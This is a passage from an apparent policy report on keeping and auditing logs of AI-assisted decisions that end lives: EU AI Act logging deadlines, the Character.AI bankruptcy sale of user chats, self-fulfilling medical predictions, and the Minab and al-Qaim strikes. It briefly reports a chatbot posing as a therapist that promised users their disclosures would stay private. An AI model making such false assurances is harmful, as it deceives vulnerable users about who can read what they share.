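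The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, can now order a company to retain data. This power mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms. It doesn't cover medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### When the duties start and which systems escape them

None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. Cuatrecasas reports that the European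 Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own later finding that the standards were available, but that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

The later date applies to medical devices. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where most of the Act no longer applies directly, but it did not move medical devices. EU device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions, so if a company sold a tool like the one in Amsterdam, the tool would probably be high-risk and need logs from August 2028. If a hospital built the tool for its own patients, the tool might not be high-risk, because device law lets hospitals make some devices in-house without an outside assessor. A general language model that summarises old files may not be a medical device, even if doctors rely on its summary when they fill in the scoring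 tool.

The logging duties for medical devices could still change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the Act's overlapping duties no longer apply. The articles it may limit include 12 and 19 but not 26. Device law seems to have no general equivalent of Article 12, so dropping that article's logging duty would be hard to justify. But in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to the part of the list that now covers machinery. Under that proposal, any duty to build logging into a medical device would have to come from device law.

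Older systems have a more lasting exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date, the Act doesn't apply to that unit or to later units of the same model unless the design changes significantly. A hospital could buy a scoring tool in 2031 and have no duty under the Act to log anything it displays, because the first copy went on sale in July 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Lawyers may dispute whether a particular public hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption should matter less for language models, since providers replace them often.

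### Standards that nobody has finished

Article 12 sets aims but leaves out the details, so technical standards will largely determine what providers log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that two such standards advanced in the spring of 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, became a final draft. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers a common set of capabilities and requirements for logging events, with a model of what information each entry holds. The companion European standard, which went out for comment, is meant to connect the technical details to the Act, so that regulators will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act.

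According to its listing for *prEN 18229-1*, the European committee CEN/CLC/JTC 21 plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, only six months before the first duties begin. The listing also shows that the draft was due to go out for comment in February 2025 but didn't until May 2026, so the new date may slip too.

VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* outlines the European draft, which covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what providers and deployers need for monitoring, what the instructions should contain, and special rules for biometric identification. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a new user. Apart from the biometric rules, none of these topics clearly concerns reconstructing a decision about one person. Such a standard could easily require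 an identifier for the person the decision is about, which most published log designs lack.

### Rules outside the EU

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general counterpart to Article 12. Various other rules cover parts of the same ground.

| Rule | What an organisation must keep or provide | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | A way of recording activity in systems that hold patients' data, and documents on compliance | Six years for the documents; none stated for the activity logs |
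| US rules for private Medicare plans | Books, records and other evidence that the government needs for audits | Ten years |
| California's 2024 law on AI in health insurance | Access for regulators who want to inspect the tool | None stated |
| California's 2025 rules on AI in employment | Data from automated decision systems | Four years |
| UK government's algorithmic transparency standard | A public description of each tool | No record of individual decisions |

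A hospital can comply with HIPAA by logging that Dr A opened the chart at 14:03, without logging what the AI tool displayed. The ten-year rule looks more useful for someone like Beth, if her insurer ran a private Medicare plan, but it doesn't mention AI predictions, so an insurer could argue that it doesn't have to keep a program's estimate of seventeen days. The California insurance law requires a clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary. It also lets regulators examine the program, but an inspector who did so two years after Beth's death might see only how the program worked by then.

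California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, eight times the EU's six-month minimum for AI logs. The EU minimum applies even when the logged decision ended someone's life, whereas a rejected job applicant knows about the rejection and can complain.

In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones's 2024 House of Lords bill proposed automatic logs for public bodies' decision systems. Under a government standard, departments publish which tools they use, which may help a family learn that there are records to request.

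### How long a death takes to reach a court

The table compares the six months with other periods that matter after a death. These periods are simplified, and some start on the day the family learns the facts.

| What happens | When | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer may delete the AI log** | **6 months after the entry** | **EU** |
| Average inquest ends | About 7 months after the death is reported | England and Wales |
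| Family's time to sue runs out | Often 2 years after the death | Many US states |
| | 3 years after the death, or after they learned the facts | England and Wales |
| | 3 years from the end of the year in which they learned the facts | Germany |
| | 5 years after they learned the facts | Netherlands |
| Hospital may destroy the chart | 5 years | US hospitals in Medicare |
| | 8 years | English NHS hospitals, for most adults |
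| | 10 years after treatment | Germany |
| | 20 years | Netherlands |

Suppose doctors in a Dutch hospital withdraw a woman's ventilator on 1 March 2029 after consulting a tool that the Act covers. The hospital may delete the log from 1 September 2029. The woman's daughter asks for the chart in March 2030 and receives Dr A's note, which the hospital must keep until 2049 but which doesn't mention AI. In 2032 she reads in a newspaper that the hospital was using a scoring tool in spring 2029. She may still be in time to sue, but the log could have been gone for almost three years, and the hospital might not have broken any rule in the AI Act.

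A coroner may ask sooner, but only if someone reports the death, and a death that doctors expected after withdrawing treatment may never reach a coroner. Seven months is also only an average, and coroners in England and Wales have to notify the Chief Coroner of any investigation that lasts more than a year. If a nurse first mentions the tool when she gives evidence at the hearing, the six months will often have passed.

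When an insurer refuses to pay, the retention period starts before the patient dies. If Beth dies two months after her insurer stops paying, her son has four months left to discover that a program was involved, find a lawyer and ask for the log. Even in the Benavides case, where the crash was obvious, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data four years after it happened.

### The case against keeping logs for years

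The longer an organisation keeps a record, the more chances criminals have to steal it. If a hospital had, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposed its logs, the chance that a given entry was exposed would be about 1 per cent over six months and 33 per cent over twenty years. In a real breach in 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, and took data about some 190 million people.

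A log of twelve codes adds little to this danger because the hospital already keeps more sensitive information in the patient's chart. Transcripts and recordings add much more because they also expose relatives, such as a daughter who may live for another forty years.

Storage costs very little. Staff time costs more, since someone must control access, answer requests and make sure software can still open the files. Even so, cost is a weak objection to keeping records of decisions this rare and serious.

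More troubling, the custodian may go bankrupt and the logs may be sold. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the company planned to auction its platform and the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The company stored each chat with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if it had flagged the user.

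The users had some reason to expect privacy. The company said in its policy that it didn't sell personal information for money. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) recounts a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged Character.AI to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale, under which the buyer could resell users' data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request. The only bidder the company had disclosed,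 Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid. In EPIC's *AI Weekly*, the privacy lawyer Calli Schroeder describes bankruptcy as a way for companies to shed their privacy obligations free of charge.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The company argues that the new owner will run the platform, and that users' information has to move with it so that users can keep their characters and chat histories. No accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

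The company's argument is partly persuasive, because patients want their charts to move when one hospital group buys another. But medical privacy law normally still binds the buyer of a hospital, whereas the attorneys general complain that almost nothing in this contract limits what the buyer may do.

Leaving out the minors' data can also deprive families of evidence. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI and alleged that its chatbots had abused him. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled her case and several others earlier in 2026. Lawsuits like these depend heavily on the chats. Keeping a living teenager's chats from a buyer is surely right. But if a teenager died last month and the parents haven't yet spoken to a lawyer, the chats may be the fullest account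 of the final weeks, and the company's announcement includes no plan for preserving them.

Under US bankruptcy law, if a bankrupt hospital can't afford to store its patients' files, the trustee must publish a notice, try to contact each patient or a relative, wait a year and then offer the unclaimed files to federal agencies before destroying them. The rule covers only health care businesses, and a software company that holds a hospital's AI logs probably isn't one. A hospital should therefore make sure its contract gives it ownership of the logs, and should take a copy before the provider is in financial trouble.

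### Sealing records, or keeping fewer of them

Much of the danger in the Character.AI sale comes from what a new owner could read and do with the chats, and sealed storage reduces that danger. If an escrow agent holds encrypted files and only one of the three parts of each key, a company that buys the agent can't open the files. Sealing also protects the daughter from curious staff, who have no reason to hear the family meeting once the hospital has finished its own review.

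The hospital could keep an ordinary copy for six months for treatment and safety reviews, then delete it and keep only the sealed one. Under the GDPR, storing encrypted data about living people still counts as processing, so the hospital would need to justify it. A possible legal claim is a reasonable justification while a family still has time to sue, and a weaker one after that.

Another approach is to keep a log for longer only if the subject dies. If the insurer in the earlier example kept the logs of the 50 members who died within three months and deleted the other 950 after six months, it would then have 95 per cent fewer logs to protect. But a member who died in the seventh month would have no log, and neither would one who permanently lost the ability to speak, unless the rule covered that too. An insurer also may not hear about the death of someone who has left its plan, and an army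 often doesn't know whom it has killed.

The trigger that preserves a log when a patient dies must also work automatically, or it will fail as often as cockpit recordings are lost because nobody pulled the circuit breaker. A hospital could link the log to its own register of deaths. A complaint, a coroner's letter or a serious-incident report should also stop the log from being deleted.

An organisation could instead keep long-term logs only for irreversible decisions. This works well for decisions about life support and military strikes, but badly for insurers' refusals, which may become irreversible only weeks later. Investigators also could not compare the decision with ordinary cases, which might show that the tool had been giving odd results all month. Keeping statistics without names would allow some of that comparison.

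For life support decisions, the best rule seems to be to keep the sealed log as long as the chart. Insurers' refusals affect many more people, most of whom survive, so it would be reasonable to keep each log until the family's time to sue has normally run out, and longer if the member has died and a dispute is still open. EU countries could adopt both rules without waiting for another amendment to the AI Act, since Article 26(6) allows national law to override it. A Dutch statute could make the AI log part of the medical file, which hospitals must keep for twenty years.

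## Finding the deaths that need review when nobody complains

Even if a hospital keeps its AI logs for twenty years, someone needs a reason to open them, usually a complaint from the person the decision was about. A reviewer rang the clinic because Anna appealed, but nobody opened Beth's file, which contained the same mistake. Relatives can complain too, but a family that expected a death and trusted the doctors probably won't.

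Patient outcomes can fail to reveal a bad AI tool. Doctors would soon stop trusting a model that kept predicting death for patients who then went home. But if they withdraw treatment because of the prediction, a patient who could have survived may die, which makes the wrong prediction look correct.

### How a wrong prediction comes true

Suppose a model assesses 100 patients on ventilators and flags 20 as certain to die. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 20, and all 20 die, though 5 of them would have lived if treatment had continued. Doctors keep treating the other 80, and 10 of them die.

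| | If doctors had treated everyone | What the hospital's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 20 flagged patients | 15 | 20 |
| Deaths among the other 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Patients the model got right | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Discrimination is the chance that the model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Five people died because of the model, and their deaths improved its scores. A model that flagged 20 patients at random would also have been counted as right about all of them.

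Philosophers and doctors call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it is older than AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage and agree with his family to let him die. According to the paper, this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

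*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* compares two patients, Avery and Blake, who both die after doctors act on a poor prognosis. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how Avery died, but Blake would have survived without it. Of the 20 flagged patients, 15 are like Avery and 5 are like Blake, and their charts may not show which are which.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm a group of patients once doctors start using it and still discriminate well. Suppose doctors stop offering radiotherapy to cancer patients with a short predicted survival, but these patients have fast-growing tumours that respond to it unusually well. They will die sooner without it, and their early deaths will match the model's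 predictions.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has not changed what happens to patients. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 75 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 75 per cent risk of death do die. Hospitals tend to be reassured when a model stays well calibrated after they introduce it.

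A reviewer can look for more deaths than the model predicted. If the model gave each of the 20 flagged patients a 75 per cent risk of death, based on patients who all received treatment, the hospital should have expected about 15 deaths. All 20 would die by chance only about once in 300 times. The log should therefore record the model's risk estimate as well as the flag, because 20 deaths among 20 patients flagged "certain to die" would not look suspicious.

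Beth's insurer has the same problem. It stops paying when the program predicts that patients will be ready to leave, and most then go home because they can't afford to stay. The insurer's data therefore match the predictions, and the program looks very accurate. Anna's case is one of the few visible errors, and only because she appealed. An army could deceive itself in a similar way if it struck a man a system had rated seven out of ten and then counted him among the enemy dead.

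These errors can also become harder to correct over time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. ECMO is a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule excludes some patients who have had stem-cell transplants, and their survival may worsen because they never get ECMO. The hospital also won't find out if ECMO improves enough to save them.

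### What only a comparison group can reveal

A log that links each flag to what doctors did next can show how much the model influenced them. Suppose the doctors recorded a first view before seeing the flag and wrote "continue" for 8 of the 20 patients. If they later withdrew treatment from all 8, a reviewer should look at those files first. If the log also shows that no doctor has disagreed with a flag in three years, the hospital has no evidence from its own patients that a flagged patient can't survive.

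*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that when a model learns from past cases, outcomes that earlier predictions influenced should get less statistical weight. It also suggests identifying decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or cases in which they continued treatment although the AI predicted a poor outcome. Both proposals depend on a log of who saw which prediction and when. Without it, a developer who collects the hospital's data for the next version of the model gets 20 deaths that all look like correct predictions.

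But no log can show how many of the 20 would have lived if their treatment had continued. To estimate that, researchers need data on similar patients who had the same prediction and stayed on treatment.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital where some patients stayed on treatment after a cardiac arrest despite poor test results. They left the hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive, and long-term follow-up showed no unexpected late recovery. This is good evidence for that hospital's method, which combined several kinds of test and usually at least seven days of observation, but it doesn't apply to a new AI model that flags different patients on day two.

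Numbers matter here too. If *n* flagged patients stay on treatment and none recovers, the true recovery rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 patients this is 26 per cent, for 60 it is 5 per cent and for 300 it is 1 per cent. So if a hospital kept treating 10 flagged patients and all of them died, it still could not quite rule out that a quarter of such patients would live, which is the error rate in the example. Hospitals would have to pool their logs to do much better. The patients who stay on treatment may also differ from the rest, perhaps because their doctors saw some reason for hope.

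A randomised trial would solve that problem, but it would mean keeping some people on ventilators against their own or their families' wishes. A more acceptable option is to run the model for a year and log its predictions without showing them to anyone. Doctors would still withdraw treatment on their own judgement, so some predictions would still be self-fulfilling, but the model wouldn't influence those decisions.

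The Amsterdam tool avoids the worst of this because it is based on doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. If someone retrained it on real decisions doctors made while using it, it would partly be learning from its own output.

### Waiting for the people involved to report

Comparison groups can show that a model is bad, but not which patients died because of it. To find those individual deaths, regulators rely mainly on companies and hospitals to report their own accidents.

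| Duty | Who reports a death | What sets it off | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A known or suspected causal link to the system | 10 days |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturer | A causal link that is at least reasonably possible | 10 days |
| US medical device rules | Hospital, to the manufacturer and the regulator | Information suggesting that the device may have caused or contributed to the death | 10 working days |
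| US order on crashes with automated driving | Manufacturer or operator | The system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | 5 days since 2025, previously 1 |

Article 73 of the AI Act will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Even then, most reports about AI in medical devices will fall under the device rules, and Article 73 will require reports about these devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

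The more serious weakness is that three of these duties apply only once someone suspects a problem, and people rarely do when a death was expected. Dr A would have to suspect that the scoring tool had misled her and then report this to a regulator. The manufacturer will usually learn of the death only if the hospital reports it.

The crash order has a much better trigger, because a company must report a fatal crash whether or not it thinks its software was to blame. A similar rule for hospitals could cover every death within, say, thirty days of a decision to limit treatment, if staff had opened an AI tool for that decision. The hospital's software could list these deaths without relying on anyone's judgment.

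Hospital staff have a poor record of reporting problems. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the federal regulator. The law has since become stricter, but in 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own incident systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff didn't report the rest mostly because they didn't think of it as something to report, and they would be even more likely to overlook an expected death.

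Companies can also report late or leave things out. In 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting some crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report, and later admitted in a criminal case that the report was false. The woman survived and there was video, but someone checking a hospital's report on a dead patient would often have only the hospital's own records.

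### Reviewing every death of a kind

The Netherlands has a stricter system for euthanasia. A doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request must report it, and one of five regional committees, each including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, reviews the file even if nobody has complained. In 2024 the committees received 9,958 reports and found that the doctor had failed to meet the legal standards of care in six of them, or 0.06 per cent.

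Such a low share is hard to interpret. Doctors who know that a committee will read their file have good reason to be careful, so the reviews may prevent most of the faults they would otherwise find. But the committees rely largely on what the doctor and a second, independent doctor have written, and a file can be in perfect order even if the conversation went differently from how the file describes it.

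The system also depends on doctors to recognise when they have performed euthanasia. Researchers surveyed Dutch doctors anonymously about a sample of deaths and estimated that doctors had reported 77 per cent of euthanasia cases in 2010. Most of the unreported cases involved drugs such as morphine, and the doctors often didn't regard what they had done as euthanasia. Dutch law treats withdrawing a ventilator as ordinary medical practice, so the committees never see those decisions.

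Deaths in England and Wales are reviewed even if nobody complains and the hospital decides that nothing went wrong. Since September 2024, a medical examiner, a senior doctor who had no part in the patient's care, must look into every death that a coroner doesn't investigate. The examiner reads the relevant records, speaks to the doctor certifying the cause of death and gives the family a chance to ask questions.

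About 570,000 people die in England and Wales each year, so most of these reviews have to be brief. Examiners pass worrying cases to a coroner or back to the hospital for a closer look. They don't rule on fault, so their work produces no figure comparable to the Dutch committees' six. They start from the chart, so if Dr A's note doesn't mention AI, they have no reason to ask for the log.

It would help a good deal to require the certifying doctor to state whether staff had consulted an AI tool about limiting treatment. The hospital's software could check the answer against the log, and the examiner would then open the log only for deaths where staff had consulted one. This wouldn't help in Beth's case, because her medical records wouldn't contain the insurer's prediction. An insurer would need its own trigger for review, such as matching its refusals against the register of deaths every month.

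### The Minab school and the labels people gave it

Public databases of AI incidents can't make up for missing reports, because they draw mainly on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the best known. Its entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* covers the strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 and says that Maven's recommendations contributed to the mistaken attack. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated and warns that it isn't the organisation's official view.

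The entry's explanation for the label "AI incident" is also AI-generated, and it never mentions the school. The reason given is that AI tools were integral to military operations that harmed people. By that standard, nearly every casualty of the campaign would be an AI incident.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published on the news site Semafor, gives a very different account. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, say the site was probably on a target list that people had built up over decades. They say analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the school was neither. Albergotti adds that AI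 would probably not have made the mistake.

The two accounts can both be true. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System combined data from radar, drones, satellites and intercepted communications, found the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans of attack. So people may have put the school on the list years earlier, and AI may still have helped decide how and when to hit it. The strike would then be an AI-assisted decision even though the fatal error was human. But neither account cites a record of what Maven displayed about this target, and much of Semafor's describes how officers normally handle such targets.

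Later reports support the explanation that the data was outdated, but they make the human failure look worse. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the military's software had alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders had bypassed those alerts for "expediency". A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites reports that one analyst had questioned the assessment of the building as early as 2019. If the software logged who saw each alert and who overrode it, investigators could quickly settle much of this from the log.

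The US investigation has moved slowly. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had provisionally found the US responsible, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to that report. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside US Central Command, which runs the war, submitted findings in April, and that Central Command was still holding them in July. A US official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

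A United Nations mission found in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had carried out the strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. US officials never answered the mission's requests for information, according to Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November. Reported death tolls range from 156 in O'Connor's article to 182 in Iranian state media.

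The US military had a procedure much like the reviews of English deaths. After a strike, analysts assess the damage in up to three stages, and in the third they go back over all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources say the third stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that nobody ordered it after Minab. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. If a review happens only when a commander asks for it, the commander with the most to lose can prevent it.

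Minab is the kind of case that gets attention, because more than 120 children died and photographs of the ruins went round the world. If a strike kills one man whom an analyst wrongly confirmed as a fighter, there will probably be no press report for a database to classify.

### Opening files at random

US and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month, by O'Connor's count. Nobody will examine them all closely, but an inspector outside the chain of command could draw a random sample of 130, or 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the strikes rested on a serious error, the sample would have about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^130) of including at least one of them.

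A sample of that size would show roughly how often things went wrong, though the file on each mistaken strike would still have a 99 per cent chance of staying closed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides. A random audit would mean that someone checked some of the files, and no officer could predict which ones.

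In a study that Helen Hogan and colleagues published in 2015, reviewers applied the same method to 3,400 randomly chosen deaths in 34 English hospitals and judged that 3.6 per cent had probably been avoidable. That is about sixty times the share of cases that the Dutch committees fault. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests how much reviewers can find in files that were not written for a committee.

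Knowing how a case ended can bias reviewers' judgement of the care. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists read identical accounts of a patient's care with different endings. They were 31 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. Auditors should therefore judge the decision before they learn the outcome, which is possible only if the records up to the decision are separate from later ones.

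The work of review depends on the number of decisions. If a hospital withdraws life support from 200 patients a year and each review takes three hours, reviewing every case takes 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year, so the hospital doesn't need to sample. Beth's insurer, which ends payment for 1,000 frail members a year, might review 100 of those decisions. At three hours each and $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $45,000, or $45 for every decision the insurer makes, far less than the price of a week's rehabilitation.

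Of the 1,000 members, 50 die within three months, and a random sample of 100 would include only about five of them. The insurer should instead review all 50 deaths and a random 50 of the 950 survivors. The survivors matter because reviewers can ring them. If eight of them say that the form overstated how far they could walk, the reviewers know to look for the same tick in the files of the dead. Beth can't tell reviewers about the physiotherapist's arm, so they can ask other patients of the same clinic.

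Someone other than the insurer has to draw the sample from a complete list. An insurer that supplied its own list could leave off embarrassing cases, so the auditor should compare the list with payment records and with the codes the insurer has sent to an outside timestamping service.

In hospitals, the audit should also include patients whose treatment continued. If reviewers look only at withdrawals, doctors will learn that they can avoid review by keeping the ventilator running, even for patients who dreaded that and can't complain about it either.

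## When the record is withheld, lost or was never made

An auditor who opens a file at random may find that the entry she needs is missing. Suppose the ventilated patient's daughter asks what the scoring tool displayed at 14:03, and the hospital gives her nothing. There are four possible reasons.

| What happened | Example | What the gap suggests | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | The tool kept no log | The hospital didn't plan for questions, or preferred not to face them | A duty to record, and a burden of proof on whoever ignores it |
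| Routine overwrote it | Software deleted the entry after six months | Usually nothing about what the entry contained | Other evidence, at the hospital's expense if it should have stopped the deletion |
| Someone destroyed it on purpose | An administrator deleted it the day the coroner's letter arrived | The administrator expected it to hurt the hospital | An inference against the hospital |
| The hospital is withholding it | The log exists, but the hospital's lawyers refuse to release it | The hospital may fear the log, or may have a legitimate secret | An order to produce it, if necessary only to a judge |

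The daughter usually can't tell whether the record was withheld, lost or never made. A court should begin by making someone at the hospital state under oath what the software logs, how long it keeps entries and who searched for this one. Even sworn answers may not be enough. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it couldn't find the crash data, and the plaintiffs learned otherwise only because the police had a second copy.

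### The al-Qaim strike

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) traces what the US military has since said about his death.

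Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven had helped identify that night's targets. In January 2025 the Air Force chief of staff signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family. The letter didn't describe the strike. In a report that summer, the Pentagon accepted that the strike had killed a civilian. By then the military had publicly admitted both the use of AI that night and the civilian's death, but never in the same statement.

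When reporters linked this strike to Moore's account in March 2026, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described, which greatly weakens the first statement. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says that none so far has examined the technology behind the choice of target. A finding of "no indication" may therefore mean only that investigators did not check whether AI was used.

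Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that the answer implies the military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments. That is the natural reading, but the record might exist in a classified system that the press office can't search, or Maven's detections might survive in one database and the list of strikes in another, with nothing to connect them, though the result for the family would be the same.

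One line in the strike file would have answered the question. An invented example:

*Strike 61, parked vehicle, al-Qaim. Proposed by: Maven detection 20931. Confirmed by: analyst 12, 2 February, 17:40.*

The words after "Proposed by" are enough. If people had found the car without AI, the line would read "analyst 12, no AI detection". The software should require one answer or the other, because a blank could mean that no AI was used or that nobody filled in the field. In 2025 the head of the agency that runs Maven said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Recording AI use would therefore hardly slow anyone down, since someone would only have to copy that label into the strike file.

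The entry would not show that Maven caused the death. Al-Rawi wasn't the target, so the car may have been what the analysts thought it was, and the mistake may have been in the estimate of who was standing nearby. Central Command says it found no error in that estimate either. But if the entry named a detection, an investigator could look up what Maven had marked and with what confidence. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent in some conditions, and Airwars lists the deserts of western Iraq among the difficult terrain.

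A court cannot obtain a record that nobody made, or punish anyone for destroying it. The only useful responses are to require the record in advance and to decide which party the uncertainty should count against if it is missing.

### Lost records and intent

For a record that did exist, US courts can draw an adverse inference, meaning that they conclude the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for electronic records. The judge asks whether

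1. the party should have kept the record because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one;
2. the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps;
3. nothing else can restore or replace it.

If all three hold and the loss harmed the other side, the judge may do what is needed to repair the harm, such as ordering the party to pay for a search or letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the record before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the whole case against that party.

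Before 2015, some federal courts inferred from negligence alone that a lost record would have hurt the party that lost it. The rule's drafters ended this because a carelessly lost record could have favoured either side. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose 100 hospitals each have one disputed death, and the log would hurt the hospital in 30 of those cases. If a server fault destroys one log in ten regardless of content, it destroys 3 harmful logs and 7 harmless ones, so a missing log is no more likely than any other to have been harmful. Now suppose instead that staff deliberately delete 12 of the 30 harmful logs and 1 of the 70 others. Of the 13 missing logs, 12 were harmful, so a court that presumes a missing log was harmful will be right 92 per cent of the time.

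The rule is sensible about what a missing record proves, but it gives little help to the families in this report. The duty to keep a record starts only when someone can expect a lawsuit, and a hospital rarely expects one over a death that everyone saw coming. If its software deletes the log after six months and the daughter first writes after a year, the hospital has done nothing wrong under the rule. According to the drafters' official note, breaking another record-keeping law doesn't by itself prove a failure to take reasonable steps to preserve records for the lawsuit. The rule also covers only "lost" information, so it doesn't apply to a log that never existed.

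Intent is also hard to prove. Even the testimony about deletion in the Benavides case led only to a finding of negligence.

### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

The UnitedHealthcare lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is mainly about records that exist. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

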